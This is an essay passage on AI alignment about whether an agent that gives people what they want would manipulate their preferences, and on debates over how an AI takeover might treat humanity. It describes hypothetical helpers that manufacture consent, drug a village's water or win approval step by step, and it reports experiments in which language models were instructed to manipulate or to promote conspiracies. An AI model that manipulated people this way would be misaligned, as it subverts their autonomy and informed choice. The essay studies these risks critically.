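Under the consent rule, the helper needs Olaf's permission to build in his bay. It could visit him all winter, make itself indispensable, and mention now and then that people think he is selfish. When it asks again in spring, he says yes. In 1922 the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of "the manufacture of consent" by those who control what the public hears. The helper, which needs Olaf's consent, manufactures it in much the same way.

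English courts face a similar problem. If someone makes a large gift to a person they trust and depend on, such as their solicitor or spiritual adviser, a court may presume undue influence unless the recipient disproves it, usually by showing that the giver had independent advice. The same rule would be sensible for Olaf, but he may have nobody independent to ask if one agent runs the schools, the news and everybody's assistants.

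Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes such an offer to a whole species. A human starship meets two kinds of aliens. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer terribly, and regard the practice as the essence of morality. The Super Happy People have abolished pain among themselves and can't bear to see it in others. They propose to edit the Babyeaters so that they eat only children who aren't yet conscious, and to edit humans so that they no longer feel pain. In return, the Super Happy People would adopt some human and Babyeater values.

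The Super Happy People's offer is neither cruel nor one-sided, and they have an uncomfortable argument for it. The humans want to stop the Babyeaters from making their children suffer, but human children also suffer without having agreed to it. Once edited, people would presumably be glad of the change. The crew are still horrified, and in one of the story's two endings they destroy a star, killing billions of people, to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

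Agreement would mean little here, because the Super Happy People are strong enough to go ahead without it. Even if they weren't, their plan would satisfy almost everyone by making three species compatible, which would mean removing the parts of human life that got in the way, such as grief and perhaps courage. Whether that is a loss depends on how much those things are worth, and the edited humans would no longer be good judges of that.

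### Minds that never complain

An agent could avoid changing anyone by making new minds that are content from the start. In Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), breeders have produced a cow-like animal that wants to be eaten, and it comes to the table to recommend its shoulder. One diner is appalled, and another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

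The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine something similar in AI, a conscious space probe whose dearest wish is to die while studying the Sun. They argue that the designers of a being with humanlike capacities should give it enough self-respect to value its own life and interests. This seems right, but the probe itself won't ask for it. Nobody has overruled its earlier wishes, because it had none, and it will approve of its design for as long as it lives. (*Whose preferences count* covers the creation of such minds to outvote everyone else.)

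The helper could do the same with the village over a few generations by leaving every living adult alone and arranging for the children to grow up indifferent to the cove. The parents' wishes would restrain it for a while, since most people care about what their children come to love. But each generation would care slightly less about the cove than the last, so its wishes for its own children would restrain the helper slightly less.

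### Asking people how they want to change

The most natural safeguard is to take into account whether and how people want their own preferences to change. For example, most of us would like to become more patient, and few would like to become addicts. Carroll and colleagues left such wishes out of their model, except where they showed up indirectly, and suggested that later models should include them.

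In Olaf's case, suppose the helper subtracts a penalty $K$ because he doesn't want it to change him. The jetty still wins whenever

$$3n - 16 > K$$

A penalty above 14 for changing him protects him over ten years, but over fifty years he needs one above 134. However much he dislikes the idea of being changed, a helper that plans far enough ahead will find changing him worthwhile if his new tastes last. His wish would therefore have to work as a veto, not as a penalty weighed against the benefits.

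If Olaf has a veto, it is unclear whether his earlier or later self should hold it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant always follows her first instruction, she can never change her mind. She can't commit herself in advance if it always follows the latest one. Always following a person's latest wish about being changed also means that the helper can use Zinke's method and alter that wish first.

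Many people also have no settled view about how they want to develop. The helper could ask them, but *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often form their preferences while answering. For instance, they judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. A helper that chose its wording carefully could often get the answer that suited it.

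### Approval before and after

A stricter rule would allow a change only if the person approved of it beforehand and still approved afterwards. This would protect people who would have refused the change and people who would later regret it. It would also rule out some changes that most people welcome. A man brought up to despise his neighbours might never have agreed to lose his contempt for them, even if he would be ashamed of it once it was gone.

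The helper can also easily get round the rule in small steps. Suppose it asks Olaf each month whether it may bring one more visitor a day than he is used to. Each time he agrees beforehand and, having enjoyed it, approves afterwards. After five years he has sixty visitors a day, which would have horrified him at the start. If the helper instead needed approval from Olaf as he was at every stage, the rule would be close to the most cautious of the eight objectives, which often permits nothing.

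Approval afterwards is weak evidence, because the influence may have produced it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. The model could move people in both directions, and those it argued into the theory rated the model as more informative and came away with more trust in AI than those it argued out of it. This makes Bob's case less far-fetched than it looks. But later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

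### A ban on bypassing reason

That last result supports a third safeguard, which is to let the agent influence people only through true information and good arguments. This would rule out drugging the water, inventing bookings and playing on Olaf's guilt. A villager who changed her mind about the cove after hearing the truth about the harbour would have little reason to complain.

A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that such a ban might prevent less influence than one would hope. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear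 or guilt. They gave the other no such instructions and told it not to deceive anyone.

On questions of public policy, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies and the second in 8.8 per cent. Both changed people's views more than information cards did, and Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. In conversations about money and health, the instructions to manipulate made the model more effective on some measures. So the tactics matter in some settings, but an agent can influence people considerably by choosing which true things to mention and in what order. The order was enough to settle what Tomas did with his inheritance.

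Much influence doesn't involve arguments. The helper only has to build the jetty and let Olaf get used to people, without ever persuading him that company is good for him. A ban on this kind of influence would cover much of ordinary life too, since people come to love music by hearing it and children by raising them, without being argued into it.

### Influence that no helper can avoid

If the helper builds the harbour, the village's children will grow up among foreign sailors and may want to travel; otherwise they will grow up among fishermen and may want to fish. Kanwal and Tran conclude that every system people interact with influences what they come to want. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of young radiologists who train on scans that an AI has already marked. The radiologists learn to spot what the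 AI marks, and the AI then learns from their agreement.

So a rule against influencing people would forbid every option a powerful agent has. Carroll and colleagues measured influence against what would have happened if the agent had never acted, but after thirty years of help nobody can know what the village would have been like without it. Doing nothing when one could easily help also shapes people, as Sen's example of the widows shows.

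A more workable rule would let the agent change people as a side effect of helping them, but never count making them easier to please as an advantage of a plan. The helper would judge the jetty by the wishes Olaf would have had without it, so it would gain nothing by making him sociable. This rule is close to one of the eight objectives, and it would remove most of the incentive to drug the water. It doesn't guarantee good side effects, however, so Derek's assistant could follow it and still make him a miserable poet.

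A mind would also need a reason to accept this rule in addition to the thin principle, and the arguments for respect differ on whether it would have one. Gauthier's bargainers would have a reason to break the rule, since Nash's rule gives less to people who are easy to satisfy. So would the kind of agent Sotala describes, which would have more predicted pleasure to enjoy if people were easier to please. Critch's norm would help if it treated a person's wishes as inside a boundary, though the agent could still influence Olaf until he let it in. Gewirth's principle is the firmest safeguard because it protects informed, unforced choice. It forbids the drug and the lies, but perhaps not the sixty visitors, since Olaf freely agreed to each of them.

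## How narrow the target remains and how much concern is enough

An agent that wants to give people what they want still has to settle at least five things: whose wants count, what shows that someone wants something, how to correct wants that rest on mistakes, what to do when wants conflict, and what to do when they change. Yudkowsky feared that a list of human values might leave out boredom. A thin principle has no list, but its rule for finding people's values may be fragile instead, because an agent that settled any of these five questions badly could still give people a future they would hate.

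How much this matters depends partly on how much people need from the agent. The helper in the village has no aims of its own, but a powerful AI might care almost entirely about something else, such as paperclips, and very slightly about people. In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about whether such slight concern would be enough in the comments on Soares's essay about the ant queen. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being 'slightly nice'?* (2024) reprints much of the exchange.

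### A trillionth of an AI's resources

Christiano accepted Soares's main point, that nothing compels other minds to share the human wish for everyone to flourish. He also thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. But he objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use their atoms for something else.

Christiano began by pointing out that people care at least a little about what animals such as cows want, even though the animals can't make trouble for them. He called this "kindness", meaning concern that existing weak agents get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which would make it at least a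 million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know. Yet a powerful AI would have so many resources that even a trillionth of them could be enough to spare humanity.

Christiano gave two reasons why traces of kindness might be common. First, evolution and training both tend to produce minds with many messy, loosely connected preferences, any of which might be kind. To use made-up numbers, if each preference separately had a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, a mind with ten preferences would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of any kindness, while a mind with a million would have a 63 per cent chance. Second, training puts almost no pressure on a mind to lose such a small amount of kindness, because keeping it sacrifices almost nothing.

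A sceptic might object that we chose to ask about kindness because we have it, and that any species could assume in the same way that its own quirks are common. Christiano agreed that this would be a good reply if he had predicted that AIs would like art, since we ask about art only because we like it. But he argued that any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, will want to know whether the AI will spare it. That seems right, though a single example is still weak evidence about how common kindness is.

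Yudkowsky argued that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict others, and a history of religion. Christiano thought a long list helped his own case, because many unrelated influences on a trait tend to average out. Other species therefore shouldn't differ from us as much as they would if kindness had depended on one accident. He could also list similar influences on AIs, which learn by imitating people and do better in training if they seem kind. But he found it persuasive that evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, enough training would remove it.

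### Soares on the many ways to care

Soares proposed the name *pseudokindness* because he thought "kindness" suggested too much. He granted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thought there were many ways to care about someone's preferences, and that few of them were the ways humans do.

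An AI might grant people's wishes, within a budget, and only the most careful people might wish for things that left them alive and well. If it set out to satisfy a baby's preferences, it might or might not let the baby grow up. It could follow what people say, what they choose, or the conclusions of someone who has thought about philosophy for a week. Soares was confident that a superintelligence could work out which of these standards people would endorse on reflection, but he doubted that it would care about that one.

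He also questioned whether humans are pseudokind themselves. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He expected humans who met a young alien civilization to do much the same, instead of just giving the aliens what they wanted. If so, humans, who are Christiano's one example of a kind mind, are not pseudokind.

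The fish also show why an AI might not keep people as they are, even if doing so took only a tiny fraction of its resources. It might be able to keep an altered version of them with the same resources, and if it liked that version even slightly better, it would have no reason to keep the original. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about conservation in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a later statement of the case from If Anyone Builds It. People who want to preserve nature would probably still change it if they could, at least by giving an anaesthetic to animals that insect larvae eat alive.

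### Asking the people concerned

Christiano thought this made helping sound much harder than it is. When ordinary people find that the creatures they are trying to help hate the proposed help, they try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. Respect for someone's preferences normally includes respect for their autonomy, so a helper could avoid killing everyone without working out anybody's extrapolated volition. Another participant added that a helper who feared spoiling an alien civilization could leave it alone.

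This is a strong reply, because a helper that asks doesn't need to get everything right at the start. If it fills Tomas's house with visitors, he can complain and it will send them home. But an AI might lack the habit of asking. It could care about what it predicts Tomas will feel, as in Sotala's hypothesis, and see no need to consult him.

Soares worried more about people who wouldn't complain. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they could endorse every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as Olaf did with his sixty visitors. Soares also feared that people would get power before wisdom. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, he said, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power.

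Christiano replied that he was asking the narrower question of whether a helper with no reason to kill some creatures would still do something to them that they considered as bad as death. He imagined the creatures talking before humans arrive. One hopes the humans will leave them alone with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure the humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures' society should look, and will change it in ways that amount to murder. Christiano thought the pessimist was wrong about humans.

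Soares now took more seriously the possibility that an AI with more or less random drives would keep existing humans alive but warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument might support this "to a threshold of at least 1 in 1000", though he wasn't sure what he would conclude. He remained much more sceptical that such an AI would do right by people in a way they would find reasonable.

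Even an AI that began with the right sort of concern might lose it. Oliver Habryka worried that it would come to prefer other possible beings to living humans (*Whose preferences count*), and different minds may reach different conclusions through reflection (*Correcting preferences for ignorance and error*).

### Other slight preferences

Christiano's argument that a mind with many stray preferences probably has a trace of kindness may also imply that it has a trace of something worse. Wei Dai asked why a misaligned AI couldn't equally spend a trillionth of its resources on enjoying the suffering of its enemies, or on exercising arbitrary power over others. He thought he might prefer, from a purely selfish point of view, an AI that killed everyone.

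Christiano answered that he had argued only against the idea that AIs would be indifferent to humans, and that an AI might well have preferences about humans that conflict with ours. He thought spite was much less likely in AIs than in humans, since he couldn't see what an AI would gain from it in training. Dai suggested that an AI might gain from spite if developers trained many AIs to compete with one another. He also suggested that trying to teach an AI a sense of justice might teach it to want revenge.

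Dai also worried that people might take the 50 per cent figure to mean an even chance of death or a small utopia, which could sound better than growing old and dying without advanced AI. Another participant pointed out that slight kindness doesn't imply a utopia, because the AI may have stronger preferences about humans that conflict with that kindness. Christiano broadly agreed, and said that his 50 per cent also covered other dangers, such as conflict during the takeover.

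Animals are an awkward example for Christiano. One commenter on the 2024 compilation agreed that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but noted that they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs. A chicken on a factory farm benefits very little from human kindness. The comparison is limited because people keep chickens for their eggs, and a superintelligence would probably have no similar use for humans. Its other preferences would be more likely to harm us if it wanted our space and materials, or had its own ideas about what humans should be like.

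### How long a description the principle needs

Researchers also describe the worry about fragility in terms of how much information it takes to specify what we value. *Complexity of value* imagines that an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might create none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness. We also can't expect to find a much shorter definition, because almost no string of 1,000 bytes can be compressed much.

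But this argument is about an AI that has to work without looking at humans any further. *Complexity of value* explicitly exempts "meta" solutions such as coherent extrapolated volition, which tell the AI where to look. A thin principle is also a meta solution, because the 1,000 bytes stay in people's heads and the principle only has to tell the AI to look there.

A pointer can be very short. Carlsmith considers a mind that already has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a thousand trillion. A 50-bit label would be enough to pick out any one of them as the mind's goal. If "what these people want" were one of its concepts, caring about that would take hardly more information than caring about paperclips.

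Some evidence from language models seems to support this. Models trained to give bad medical advice may also start to praise Hitler, and a few directions in a model's internal activity often control the change. A participant in the debate on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* took this as a sign that models represent morality in a very small space. Another replied that it shows only that the model has a simple way of marking judgments it has already learned to make, not that values have a short description. The reply seems right, but the pointer to values is still short, because the model has already learned the long description.

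The difficulty is that "what these people want" isn't one concept. If Anyone Builds It lists ways in which an AI could care a little about "free people getting what they want" and still produce a terrible future. Several of them come from bad answers to the five questions:

| What the agent has to settle | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whose wants count | All animals count almost equally, so the AI builds a paradise for nematodes |
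| What shows that someone wants something | The AI grants every wish, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity |
| How to correct wants | The AI satisfies the spite and vengefulness that people might have outgrown |
| What to do when wants conflict | The AI leaves people alone in a simulation, and whoever masters it first rules for ever |
| What to do when wants change | The AI governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years |

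Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these futures, since they doubt an AI would care even this much. They concede that pointing at human preferences is much easier than listing them, and that humanity might one day learn to do it, but they don't think current training methods are precise enough.

Suppose each of the five settings has four options. There are then $4^5 = 1{,}024$ versions of the principle, and it takes only ten bits to say which one we mean. If $k$ of the four options are acceptable at each setting, the share of versions that pass is

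$$\left(\frac{k}{4}\right)^5$$

With three acceptable options, about 24 per cent of versions pass. With two, about 3 per cent do, and with one, only 1 in 1,024. So a short principle can still be hard to hit by chance. And a principle is short only if the agent already understands the options. "Correct people's mistakes as a sensible friend would" is a simple instruction to someone who has had sensible friends, but explaining it to anyone else might take a book.

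These percentages are shares of the possible versions. They are probabilities only if every option is equally likely and the settings are independent, and neither assumption is very plausible. An AI that learned from human writing would be more likely to pick up the options humans use. If it had a 90 per cent chance of picking up an acceptable option at each setting, and the settings were independent, it would have a 59 per cent chance of passing.

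The settings probably aren't independent, though, since one cause could affect all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI picks up the human way of helping as a whole. If it does, it has a 95 per cent chance of getting each setting right, and if it doesn't, a 25 per cent chance. Its overall chance of getting any one setting right is then 60 per cent. If the five settings were independent, it would have an 8 per cent chance of getting them all right, but in this example the chance is 39 per cent.

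The count also depends on how finely we divide the options. Suppose three of the four options for each setting are acceptable. If we split the bad one into ten slightly different bad ones, the share of acceptable combinations drops from 24 per cent to less than a tenth of 1 per cent, though nothing about any AI has changed. Settings can also interact. Following people's latest wishes may be fine for an agent that leaves those wishes alone, but disastrous for one that is free to alter them.

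This partly explains the disagreement. Soares thought the target was narrow because there are so many ways to care about preferences, while Christiano thought it was fairly wide because of how the one known kind of helper behaves. Which of them is right about AIs depends on how training selects among the possibilities, so counting the possibilities can't settle the question.

### Keeping people alive

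How much concern is enough also depends on what people hope for. They might hope just to survive, or to live well by their own standards, or for the future to contain most of the value it could.

An AI might need very few of its resources to keep humans alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, assumes that an AI with no motive to protect people would probably kill them as a by-product of industry, for example by boiling the oceans. Keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. Greenblatt estimates that this would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth. Similarly, Christiano said in 2023 that he didn't think humans had to die at all if an AI would spend a billionth of its resources on keeping them alive.

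Providing for people would take the largest share of the AI's resources early on, when it has the least. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts, roughly twenty times what humanity uses now but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could power shelters for everyone but couldn't keep the fields and forests in daylight. If the AI later controlled ten billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth would be a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive today.

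Greenblatt gives three reasons slight concern might still fail to save people from this expansion. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a large loss. Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get round to saving people, as people and organizations rarely get round to things they barely care about. Slight concern would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself if killing them made the takeover more likely to succeed.

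Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that took over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. This leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adding the other dangers, Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent, and expects about half of all people to die. Greenblatt says these estimates are rough guesses.

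The 85 per cent includes the possibility that someone else, such as an alien civilization, would pay the AI to spare us, so not all of it reflects kindness. A commenter on the notes put the total at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with only about 1 per cent for the AI's own preferences. The commenter thought that developers who made an AI care about humans in the right way would probably also have prevented the takeover.

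An AI's slight concern for humans might also disappear before it helped anyone. One commenter on the 2024 compilation expected many AIs to build further AIs and compete for resources. Those that used no resources on humans would grow slightly faster, so after enough generations there might be no concern left. A patient AI could avoid this by competing as hard as the others and helping humans only once it was secure. People would have to survive until then, perhaps only as stored records.

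### Living well by their own lights

The same commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave an example of an AI that would let people survive and do little more for them. Suppose it counts each person it kills as −1, each star it gives to humans as +10 and each star it uses itself as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would accept a delay to avoid killing them. But it would give people only what they needed to stay alive and never a star, because it values using a star itself a hundred times as much.

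A slightly more generous AI would easily have enough resources to let everyone live well, since even a thousandth of a billion stars is a million stars. People would then need the AI to understand what a good life is for them, or to listen to them when it got this wrong. It would also have to stop them from enslaving one another, which more resources alone wouldn't do.

The number of acceptable options at each setting therefore depends on the standard. One participant in the 2023 exchange pointed out that almost any way of reading people's desires should show that they don't want to die. So if the standard is survival, three options in four might well be acceptable. Far fewer would let Tomas spend his evenings as he would wish, keep the forty villagers' cove as it is, and allow Liv to grow up wanting something else. An AI with slight concern for people seems considerably more likely to keep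 them alive than to give them lives they would be glad to have.

These two standards overlap in Greenblatt's estimates. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent into something they would consider as bad as dying. Soares came to think warped humans were a more likely outcome, and they would count as dead under this definition.

### Most of the value the future could have

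In *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, meaning one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. This demands far more than living well. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) groups permanent disempowerment with extinction as a failure to survive. People who lived happily on a billionth of the universe while an AI ran the rest would have failed by this standard.

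If value grows in proportion to resources, a simple formula shows why. Let $s$ be the share of resources that people control, $h$ the value they create with each unit, and $a$ the value the AI creates with each unit of the rest, where the best possible use of a unit scores 1. The value of the future is then

$$V = sh + (1-s)a$$

When $s$ is a billionth, $V$ is almost exactly $a$. Even if people used their share perfectly, nearly everything would depend on what the AI did for its own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that to be worth very little, and they would consider it a tragedy if humanity were confined to a "terrarium", even if everyone inside was happy.

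Others are less sure that $a$ would be small. In the 2023 exchange, Christiano described the view that "paperclips" is a misleading example because paperclips are so sterile. On this view, an AI's real desires might be strange but varied, and might come from a process much like the one that produced ours. If that is right, most of the future's value would come from what the AI wanted for itself, and its slight respect for people would add almost nothing.

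If an agent's only aim were to give people what they want, $s$ would equal 1 and the value of the future would be $h$. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even this would be enough. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and at peace with each other and nature. This society could still be making a serious moral mistake that nobody noticed. Its people might own digital minds who deserved rights, or might have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well. They might also be content with one solar system when a galaxy could hold billions of times as much flourishing.

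Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value implies that if the common-sense utopia were worth only 1 per cent of the best feasible future, we would have to prefer a 2 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia. Most people would surely take the utopia. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for such a gamble doesn't mean it would be right to choose it. But they find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral view on which a mostly great future is easy to reach.

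A future with only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible one could still be a very good place to live. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as barren or hollow. The joy, freedom and discovery in them would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved. Someone who mainly wants Liv and her grandchildren to flourish could therefore be satisfied with a billionth of the best feasible value, while someone who wants the galaxies full of life would regard the same outcome as an almost total loss.

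Forethought thinks the most likely way to reach a mostly great future is for some people to aim at what is best and trade with everyone else. If an AI gave people all the resources, they could still make such trades with one another, but if they had only a billionth, they would have almost nothing to offer the AI that held the rest.
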